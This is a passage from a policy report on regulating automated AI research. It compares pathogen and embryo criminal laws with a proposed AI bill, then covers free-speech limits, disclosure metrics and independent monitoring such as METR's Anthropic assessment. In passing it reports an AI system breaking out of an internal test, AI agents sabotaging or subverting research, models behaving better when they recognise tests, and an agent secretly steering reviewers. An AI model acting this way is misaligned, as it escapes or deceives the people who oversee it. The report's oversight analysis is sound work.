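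Two other results fit the chilling-effect argument more closely. Turnover among authors increased in the regulated fields but not in *Klebsiella* research, which suggests that many newcomers tried the work and left. American scientists also wrote fewer anthrax papers with foreign colleagues, but only in research without live, virulent bacteria. The strictest controls did not apply to that work, so scientists may have been avoiding the whole subject. But Ebola researchers collaborated more with foreigners after 2002, which is hard to explain if the laws had caused general alarm.

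Some laboratories also destroyed their samples. KUNC's *Curbs on pathogens pose dilemma for scientists* (2011) reports that the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall surveyed their colleagues and documented 13 episodes in which scientists had destroyed microbial strains. Imperiale cautioned that the survey could not show how common this was and might have missed cases. Old collections can be valuable. Stored influenza viruses, for example, helped researchers understand a later pandemic strain. Fear of prosecution is one possible motive for the destruction, but Morse notes that some laboratories may have been unable to afford to keep samples under the new rules.

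Morse cites a survey in which 93.4% of investigators who worked with these pathogens said that the government should regulate select agents, although many worried that an accidental violation could damage their careers.

The benefits of the rules are harder to determine because, as Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025) point out in *Trimming tiers*, the government has no mechanism for evaluating whether the rules reduce the risk. They also found that the government had changed its most restricted category only twice since creating it, both times by adding a pathogen. A list of forbidden AI abilities could be just as hard to shorten, even after researchers learned that one of the abilities was harmless.

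### Thomas Butler's missing plague vials

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a leading plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. The FBI and local police sent 60 investigators. Butler eventually told them he had accidentally destroyed the vials, and prosecutors charged him with lying to the FBI.

They also examined the rest of his work. According to Brickley's *Of Cuffs and Custodians*, a grand jury first indicted him on 15 counts, none of which alleged a breach of the new select-agent regulations. Four months later it added 54 more, most of which accused him of diverting clinical-study payments that should have gone to the university.

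According to *United States v. Butler* (2005), in which the Fifth Circuit upheld the convictions, the jury acquitted Butler of both charges of lying to the FBI and nine charges of illegally transporting plague. It convicted him on 47 counts, 44 of which concerned his contracts. The other three arose from one package of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without an export licence and labelled "laboratory materials".

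The Los Angeles Times' *Doctor Is Sentenced Over Bioterror Scare* (2004) reported that Butler had faced up to 240 years in prison. The judge sentenced him to two years, and he agreed to retire from the university and surrender his medical licence. He had already served his sentence by the time the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in May 2006, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

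Many scientists saw the prosecution as a warning. When the trial began, four American Nobel laureates said the Justice Department's determination to jail Butler sent a strong message to researchers (Miller, *Nobel Laureates declare support for Butler*). The student newspaper PSU Vanguard quoted Paul Keim, a geneticist who had advised the government on the anthrax attacks, as saying "this case has been chilling". He said scientists now had to worry about criminal prosecution whenever they did something in the laboratory.

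The appeals court's account is less sympathetic to Butler. He reported the vials missing four days after the university warned him of a further investigation into his contracts. He also had reason to know the export rules, since he had properly shipped infectious or otherwise dangerous materials more than 30 times and kept a document in his office explaining that plague exports needed a permit. But researchers elsewhere were reacting to news of his arrest, two years before the court record appeared. A law can therefore have a chilling effect even if judges and juries apply it sensibly.

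Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reports that he faced prison and large fines under the Patriot Act, and was left with a record that might keep him out of the military. The AI counterpart might be a student who keeps an old model on a university server after the law makes it illegal.

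Butler's case is also relevant to how companies would respond to accidents. Investigators came because he reported the missing vials, and they then found grounds for charges that had little to do with the vials. An AI researcher who discovered that a model had copied itself out of a test environment might reasonably fear that reporting it would lead to charges over other matters. A law that relies on people to report such events quickly should protect them from prosecution for what they report, unless they caused the harm deliberately.

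### Embryo research in Britain and Germany

Britain and Germany both passed criminal laws on embryo research in 1990, but Britain combined its law with a licensing system. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, scientists may create or use human embryos for research only with a licence from a specialist regulator. Working without one carries up to two years in prison. No licence can permit anyone to keep an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak (an early sign of the body's layout), whichever comes first. Breaking this rule carries up to 10 years.

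The Act also gives licensed scientists a defence if they took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence to avoid committing the offence. In England and Wales, nobody can prosecute under it without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

British scientists have done some of the world's most controversial embryo research under this law. In 2004 the regulator licensed a team at Newcastle to create cloned embryos for stem-cell research. In 2016 it allowed the biologist Kathy Niakan to edit the genes of human embryos, the first such approval by a national regulator. Scientists in Newcastle also developed a technique to prevent inherited mitochondrial disease, and in 2025 doctors there reported that eight children had been born with its help.

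Britain also provides direct evidence that researchers can work close to a clear limit. In 2016 a Cambridge team led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz grew human embryos in the laboratory for 13 days, then ended the experiment because of the 14-day rule. Scientists unsure whether the limit was 10 days or 14 would probably have stopped sooner.

Germany's Embryo Protection Act forbids using an embryo for any purpose other than preserving it, which rules out research that would destroy it. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. In 2002 Germany passed the Stem Cell Act, which allows scientists to import certain embryonic stem cells if the cells were derived abroad before a fixed date and the scientists obtain a permit. Importing or using the cells without a permit is also punishable by up to three years in prison.

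Germany's Stem Cell Act restricted research without ending it. The neuroscientist Oliver Brüstle received the first permit in December 2002, and the authorities have since approved more than 100 projects. But German scientists feared prosecution for working with colleagues abroad on stem cells produced after the Act's 2002 cut-off date, even where the work was legal. In 2006 the country's main research funding agency called for a change in the law, partly because of this risk. Two years later parliament limited the offence to cells in Germany and moved the cut-off date to 2007.

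The clearest German example of a chilling effect comes from medicine. For nearly 20 years, doctors generally believed that the Embryo Protection Act prohibited testing embryos for serious genetic diseases before implanting them, so couples went abroad for the tests or did without them. In 2006 a Berlin doctor who had performed such tests risked prison by reporting himself to prosecutors to find out whether they were legal. Germany's highest criminal court ruled in 2010 that he had committed no crime. Parliament then passed a law that restricted the tests but allowed them in serious cases.

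The comparison between Britain and Germany shows that criminal penalties can coexist with an active research field if scientists can get permission and can tell where the limit is. It does not prove that licensing made British science stronger, because the two countries also differed in public attitudes and research funding, and Germany's history of abusive medical research influenced its politics. Germany's ban on destructive embryo research did what legislators intended, and its other effects came mainly from uncertainty about related research.

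### China's offence after He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. China had ethical guidelines against implanting such embryos, but no criminal law specifically against it. Prosecutors charged He with practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000.

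In March 2021, China created a specific offence of implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo into a human or an animal. The maximum sentence is three years in prison if the circumstances are serious and seven if they are especially serious. Laboratory research on gene-edited embryos remains legal, subject to ethical rules that include a 14-day limit.

There is little evidence on how well China's law deters people, because few scientists were trying to do what He Jiankui did. The law's design is more informative. The crime begins when someone implants the edited embryo, so Chinese scientists do not have to guess whether an experiment might eventually lead to a gene-edited child. A rule requiring human approval before anyone uses AI agents' results to train a successor would draw a similar line.

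### What carries over to AI

The older laws offer legal routes that S. 5493 would deny to systems with a precursor trait.

| Law | Crime | Maximum term | Legal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot Act | Possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification | 10 years | Bona fide research |
| Britain's 1990 Act | Embryo research without a licence | 2 years | A licence |
| Britain's 1990 Act | Keeping an embryo beyond the 14-day limit | 10 years | None |
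| Germany's Embryo Protection Act | Using an embryo for research | 3 years | None |
| Germany's Stem Cell Act | Importing or using embryonic stem cells without a permit | 3 years | A permit for older cells |
| China's 2021 offence | Implanting a gene-edited embryo | 7 years | None, but laboratory editing is legal |
| S. 5493 | Developing a system with a precursor trait | 20 years | None; a charter covers other advanced AI |

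Britain's approach would be difficult to copy exactly. Any embryologist can count 14 days and get the same result, but automated AI research has no natural equivalent. A model's measured ability depends on the test, and AI takes over research gradually. A law could still draw a clear line at a specific decision, such as starting a large training run, but that line would be less closely tied to the danger.

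Even Britain's line needed fixing when the science changed. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning within weeks, and higher courts later reversed the ruling. Scientists can now also grow embryo-like structures from stem cells, and a rule that counts days from fertilisation does not easily cover them. AI methods change much faster, so Congress would have to revise a line for AI more often.

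Pathogen law has a different advantage in that it governs physical objects. A laboratory can lock up a vial, record who handles it and destroy it. The system is imperfect because bacteria multiply and some select agents occur in nature, but scientists normally know whether they have one. An AI model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy in minutes. It may also have a forbidden ability that its owner doesn't know about because nobody has run the right test.

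Pathogen law also relies on the purpose of the research. Congress could copy its "bona fide research" exception for people who build dangerous models to study them, but almost any developer could describe its work as safety research. Britain's licensing system handles this better because a regulator examines the project before it begins. Under a similar system for AI, small laboratories would need simple applications and quick decisions, because delays could drive them out even without the threat of prison.

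The evidence from these fields supports a limited version of the chilling-effect objection. Researchers have avoided lawful work when they were unsure what a criminal law covered, and strict controls have made some research much more expensive. But anthrax and Ebola research grew under the threat of prison, helped by public money, and British embryologists worked up to a clear legal limit. S. 5493 carries a much longer sentence than the older laws and is far less clear about what it prohibits, so it would probably have a stronger chilling effect than any of them.

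### Free speech and the right to do research

Germany's constitution expressly protects freedom of research, but it also protects human dignity, so it did not prevent the Embryo Protection Act. The US Constitution does not mention research, so scientists who challenged a ban would have to rely mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Publishing a paper on automated AI research is clearly speech. Running an experiment is closer to conduct, and the Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to do scientific research. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest. It held that the government may restrict conduct that includes an element of speech if it has an important purpose other than suppressing expression and restricts no more speech than that purpose requires. Preventing the loss of control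 over AI would probably count as such a purpose, so a First Amendment challenge to a narrow ban on training certain systems is unlikely to succeed.

A ban on publishing the methods would be much harder to defend in court. The closest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Its writer, Howard Morland, had used unclassified sources and interviews. Courts very rarely allow the government to block a publication in advance, but Judge Robert Warren did so, warning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

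The injunction lasted about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper in Wisconsin published similar information, and the magazine printed its article that November. No appeals court decided whether Warren had been right, so the case is weak precedent, but it shows that a judge may allow censorship when the feared harm is extreme. Censoring AI research would be harder to justify, because hydrogen bombs already existed and Congress had passed a law restricting information about them, while nobody can yet say which paper would make a dangerous form of self-improvement possible.

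Computer code falls between publishing and conduct because people can read it and machines can run it. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, but US export rules required him to get a licence first. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing rule was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The panel's decision is therefore influential but not binding.

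Other appeals courts have since agreed that code can be speech but have allowed the government to regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It reasoned that the order targeted the program's function, not the ideas it expressed. A court could treat software for automating AI research the same way.

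Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Programmers read source code to learn from each other, but nobody can learn much by reading the billions of numbers in a model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued on this basis in 2024 that there is no general constitutional right to distribute weights. An opponent could answer that researchers share weights, much as they share data, so that others can check and build on their findings. No appeals court appears to have decided whether such a right exists or whether training a model is speech.

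Legal opinion is also divided on whether the First Amendment protects what AI models produce. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it often does, partly because people have a right to receive information. Peter Salib took the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if higher courts protect such output, a company would not necessarily have a right to train whatever model it liked.

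Automation may weaken a developer's free-speech claim. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a social media company expresses a human choice when it leaves AI to decide which posts to remove. A similar question would arise if AI agents designed a successor using code that no person had read. An engineer who writes and shares a training program is communicating with other engineers, but it is much less clear whose ideas the code expresses when AI writes it and no person reads it.

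S. 5493 does not appear to ban publishing itself, so a scientist could probably post a general paper about training methods without committing a crime. Knowingly giving tailored advice to a team building a banned system would be riskier, since the First Amendment does not normally protect people who intentionally help others commit a particular crime. Publishing weights would be riskier still, because even if a court treated the upload as speech, everyone who downloaded the model might possess something illegal.

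## What mandatory disclosure would reveal

A disclosure law would let a company keep automating its research but require it to report how far the automation had gone. In the fullest version researchers have proposed, every frontier developer would record how much of its research AI leads, which decisions AI makes, and how often AI agents break the company's rules. It would send this information to a regulator every few months in a standard format, and an outside auditor would check it. The regulator would publish some of the information and keep the rest confidential. If the information showed a sharp rise in automation, the regulator could ask for an explanation, send inspectors, or use any power another law gave it to slow the work.

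No law in force in December 2026 includes all of these steps. The bill before Congress on this subject includes only a few.

### A reporting duty that companies can decline

On August 29, 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) in the House. In a press release, Whitesides warned that when machines train machines, "small glitches can snowball into major security risks fast".

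The bill would work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The bill would direct NIST to track how well AI systems can do AI research, and to test for that ability in every evaluation under such an agreement. Each new agreement would also have to include a promise by the developer to disclose, when NIST's director asks, how far AI had helped to build the model under test. The bill gives three examples of what the director could request:

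- any measure of this that the company already keeps in the ordinary course of business
- an estimate of how much AI did without human review
- the method behind that estimate.

A company could avoid disclosure by not signing a testing agreement. The bill forbids the director to sign one without the disclosure clause, but it does not require any developer to sign and contains no penalty. The director would assess trends from the information, "if any", that companies disclosed, which suggests that the drafters expected gaps in disclosure. A company that signed and then ignored a request for information would probably risk little more than losing its testing agreement, though lying in reply could be a federal crime.

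The clause could leave the government knowing less than it does now. A developer that lets CAISI test its models but considers its internal figures too sensitive to share might withdraw from testing. Companies have reasons to stay, including the credibility that government tests give their products, so this may be rare. Congress could remove the risk by requiring developers to disclose the figures whether or not they take part in testing.

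The bill would also miss part of what worries its sponsors. They point to the AI system that broke out of an internal test in July, which no federal agency had anticipated. But the bill would not require companies to report such incidents, and companies would face its questions only when CAISI is about to evaluate a model before deployment. A company could use a powerful model internally for months before anyone asked about it.

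PolicyRisk's tracking page for the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act lists the bill as H.R. 10180, with the status "introduced". Like S. 5493, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Parts of the industry support the general idea. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 blueprint in which OpenAI proposed that CAISI measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also wanted Congress to write the main state laws on frontier AI into federal law and bar states from going further, so it could also have gained from the federal reporting it backed.

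### What existing rules require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally and from a model getting around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

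Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly analysis. A steady rise in automation would not count as an incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's law. The European Union's code of practice covers similar topics, but it also specifically requires companies that sign it to describe to the EU's AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding, and a company that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

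| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires on internal use | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published framework; confidential risk summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 | Model report to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
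| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Introduced | Answers on request, under a testing agreement | None |

For a developer with $100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $3 billion, or 3,000 times the Californian fine for a single violation. But the AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so lawyers can dispute whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only to build the next one.

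None of the laws in force requires developers to report a figure for how much research AI performs. The California Legislature declared in *California SB 53* (2025) that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law lets each developer decide how to describe its internal use of AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly judge in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that mandatory rules in general either fail to cover internal research adequately or do not specify what companies should measure.

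California may be the first to fill the gap. In November 2026, a state report recommended transparency into automated AI research and the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order the shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

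Congress could still override the states. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that a federal draft from June could displace three state laws on frontier developers. In July the draft's sponsors introduced part of it as a separate bill, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers (the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By December, none of the major federal proposals would have overridden stronger state laws, according to Transformer.

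### Fourteen ways to measure automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that a legislature could choose from, and assesses how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive it would be to share.

| Measure | Effort to collect | Sensitivity | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Low | Low | Tests are tidier than real projects, and answers can leak into training data |
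| AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate | Results depend on how skilled the people are |
| How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | It does not show whether AI would try this unprompted |
| Tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | Low | Low to moderate | Models may recognise the test and behave better |
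| Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | The fall may have causes other than automation |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Low | Low | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Moderate to high | High | Staff may play down AI's part to protect their reputations |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | A change in company priorities also shifts time |
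| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies define defects differently and never find some of them |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | An AI that hides its attempts lowers the count |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Hiring may continue until AI can do the last human tasks |
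| Division of computing among training, experiments and AI agents | Low to moderate | High | More efficient software also changes the split |
| Computing's share of research spending | Low | Moderate | Chip prices and larger training runs also raise it |
| What AI may do without human approval | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Written permissions may not match practice |

Computing's share of spending can mislead, even though it is objective and easy to collect. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so computing's share is 75%. If AI let the company cut the other $2 billion by half, the share would rise to 86%. If chip prices instead rose by half and nothing else changed, it would rise to 82%. A regulator who saw only the percentage could easily mistake a chip shortage for automation.

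The remedy is to read several measures together. If computing's share rose while the company moved chips from serving customers to running its own research agents, automation would be a much more likely explanation than prices. Similarly, AI's growing role in major decisions would be more worrying if defects in its work were also rising.

The measures that companies already publish, such as test scores, tend to be easy to produce and reveal little to competitors. For confidential reports to governments, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest four others: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, its attempts at subversion, how computing is divided, and computing's share of spending. The last two come almost directly from records that companies keep for their own budgets. The first two would require new surveys or monitoring software, and they would reveal the most about whether people are still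 in control.

### What the figures could settle

Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider requiring standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. Their co-authors include Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Having Pachocki and Clark as co-authors makes it harder for either company to argue that reporting is unworkable, though it does not commit them to support a particular bill.

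The paper groups the information by what it would help governments judge: whether an intelligence explosion is likely, whether one has begun, and whether people are losing oversight of the research. The likelihood of an explosion depends partly on what economists call the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI did all the research, each doubling of efficiency would also double the number of AI researchers that the same chips could run. With *r* = 1.5, doubling the research effort would make the software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the workforce would grow faster each round and progress would accelerate. With *r* = 0.5, the software would become only about 1.4 times as efficient, and progress would fade. With *r* = 1, progress would continue at a steady pace.

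Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates for *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. These estimates are very uncertain, and improving them requires figures that only the companies have on how they divide research spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do the research.

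Company records could also help settle the dispute over computing bottlenecks. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. The bottleneck is much weaker if small experiments reliably predict what will work at full scale. Developers run small experiments all the time and could report how often the results held at full scale.

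To detect the start of an intelligence explosion, governments would need to know what fraction of research contributions come from AI and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. To judge a company's oversight of its AI systems, they would need to know how it decides to give those systems a larger role, where it uses them in major decisions, who supervises them, and what has gone wrong.

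Participants in the Georgetown workshop doubted that more data would soon end their disagreement. But figures on spending and experiments would be harder to explain away than another rise in test scores, because those who expect rapid progress and those who expect a plateau predict different figures.

### How an average can hide an automated line of research

Pistillo and colleagues warn that a company-wide figure can hide the development that matters most. In the invented example below, AI leads 26% of the work at both companies, the same share Anthropic reported for itself in August.

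| Line of research | Share of all work | AI-led at Company A | AI-led at Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 30% | 20% | 26% |
| Running large training jobs | 20% | 10% | 26% |
| Evaluation and safety | 40% | 20% | 26% |
| Making training more efficient | 10% | 100% | 26% |
| Whole company | 100% | 26% | 26% |

A regulator who received only the average share of research work done by AI could not tell Company A and Company B apart. At Company B, people do most of the work in every line of research. At Company A, AI leads every task in the search for more efficient training methods, from choosing experiments to interpreting results. People still supervise this work, but it is effectively automated, and its discoveries make every later model cheaper to train.

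Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level of automation for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. A regulator would have to set the categories, because companies that set their own could avoid flagging a line of research by combining it with other work. If Company A combined its efficiency research with its large training jobs, AI would lead only 40% of the combined work, and the company would have nothing to flag.

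They also propose measures of whether human review still works. One is the time between an AI agent's action and a person's fix. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but another two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the run. A surge of alerts would cause longer delays. Anthropic normally does about 50 human reviews a week, and at that rate 5,000 alerts would take about 100 weeks to clear, though the company could presumably add reviewers in an emergency.

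Another measure is how often people reject a bad proposal. A company would plant flawed proposals among those its AI agents submit for approval, then count how many of them the reviewers rejected. The Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners similarly, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens. A recent trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite shows why such tests are needed. People in it chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. Planted tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, though, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

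### Whether reporting would change anything

The most obvious objection to disclosure is that, under SB 53, a developer could file an accurate summary of its internal risks and carry on. Many of the proposed measures also record automation that has already happened, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that there may be little time left to intervene by the time the results look alarming.

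How much disclosure would reveal depends on how often companies report. Quarterly reports would have shown the six-month jump in Claude's share of Anthropic's research while it was happening, whereas an annual report might not have shown it until it was over.

Supporters of disclosure reply that lawmakers need evidence before they can write good limits. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect information about risks without committing early to rules that may not work. This is reasonable if the danger builds up over years, but if it could arrive within months, a government would need the power to act on reports in place before the first one came in. California's recommendations therefore pair transparency with the authority to impose a cap or a shutdown.

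Reporting can also change behaviour without an order from a regulator. In 1986 Congress required American factories to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals, without telling them to release less. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, and many people credited public embarrassment. But in 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors. For lead and nitric acid, the large reported declines did not match the readings.

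An AI law that relied on embarrassing companies would have to make them publish their figures. Confidential reports put no public pressure on companies, so their value depends on whether officials read them and are willing to act.

### Flattering figures

The toxic-chemical reports also show the second problem, that companies control the numbers. Frontier developers already choose different measures. Anthropic publishes overall levels of automation, while OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at the same list of research tasks. Both figures can be accurate, but nobody can use them to compare the companies.

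A company might want to look more automated to investors and customers, who may be impressed by large productivity gains. It would have reason to understate its automation to a regulator that could cap it, and more reason if prosecutors could use the report as evidence.

Even an honest company can misread its own data. Redwood Research disputed Anthropic's interpretation of its own staff survey, and the two reached very different conclusions about how close a doubling of progress was. Redwood could challenge the interpretation only because Anthropic had published the result and its reasoning. This is a good reason to require companies to disclose their methods along with their results, as the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would allow NIST to do.

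Some measures also stop being informative. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, so that share can't rise much even if automation goes much further. A regulator would have to replace such measures, which is easier if the law lets an agency choose them.

Standard definitions would limit companies' ability to choose flattering figures, but they would not reveal false ones. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, criticizes self-reporting for leaving companies "grading their own homework". The usual remedy is to have outsiders check the figures.

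### Public and confidential reports

Detailed reports could also speed up the research they are meant to help monitor. If a company revealed that its progress had accelerated after it moved a third of its computing from training to AI research agents, rivals would know to try the same thing. In 2024, many developers stopped publishing how much computing power went into their models, partly for competitive reasons.

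Disclosure rules should give the public and the regulator different information. The public could see which decisions a company reserves for people, general descriptions of incidents, and broad levels of automation. Only the regulator could see how the company divides its computing power, the details of security failures, and the methods behind any acceleration. SB 53 already works somewhat like this. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* summary, incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law.

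Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments could collect figures as industry-wide totals. In a large industry, this would hide each company's figures, but there are only a few frontier developers. If two companies reported and the regulator published an average of 50%, the one that had reported 40% would know that the other had reported 60%. With four or five companies, one that had good information about most of its rivals could still estimate the remaining company's figure.

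If the reports were confidential, voters and outside researchers could not tell whether the government was ignoring a warning, and the regulator's files would attract spies. A sensible compromise would be to publish a summary of each report after a delay, once the technical details had lost most of their commercial value.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, a company could also argue that a reporting law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required pregnancy clinics to display certain notices.

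Courts are more tolerant of requirements to state plain facts than of other compelled speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in their advertising if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Judges disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising.

The most threatening precedent for a disclosure law in California is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). State law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The Ninth Circuit found parts of the law probably unconstitutional because they made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could make the same argument against a duty to assess whether its research might cause a catastrophe, but its argument would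 be much weaker against a duty to report how many chips ran its research agents each quarter. Legislators who want a law to survive should therefore ask for counts, spending and permissions before they ask for predictions.

Requiring confidential reports is also legally safer than requiring public ones. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission what shares it held. A federal appeals court upheld the duty to report to the commission, which needs such information to regulate the market. The court did not decide whether the commission could then publish the information over the manager's objection.

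A company might also argue that publication would destroy its trade secrets and that the government must pay for the loss. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that the government can owe compensation when it promises to keep data confidential and then publishes it. A company that hands over data knowing that the law allows publication has a much weaker claim, so Congress should say at the start which figures will become public.

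The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would be the hardest of these measures to challenge as compelled speech, because a company would have to answer NIST's questions only if it had agreed to. Congress could require every frontier developer to answer, but the government would then have to defend that requirement in court.

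## What independent monitors can check and stop

Outside monitors can check a company's figures on automated research only if the company does not control the monitors. How much control the company has depends on who pays the monitors, who appoints them, what they may see, and whether they may publish their findings or halt the work.

Who pays a monitor matters less than whether the company being monitored can refuse or replace it. American national banks fund nearly all the budget of their main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. But the fees are compulsory, a bank can neither choose its examiners nor turn them away, and the agency can order it to stop an unsafe practice. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was in a much weaker position because Enron had hired it and could replace it. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting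 and other non-audit work, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it a lot of income.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

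The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
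| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

There would be hardly any acceleration to explain if the true figure is at the bottom of the second range. METR said the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. The scores also cover only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely they track broader ability.

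Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the effects simply add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

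### The missing evidence

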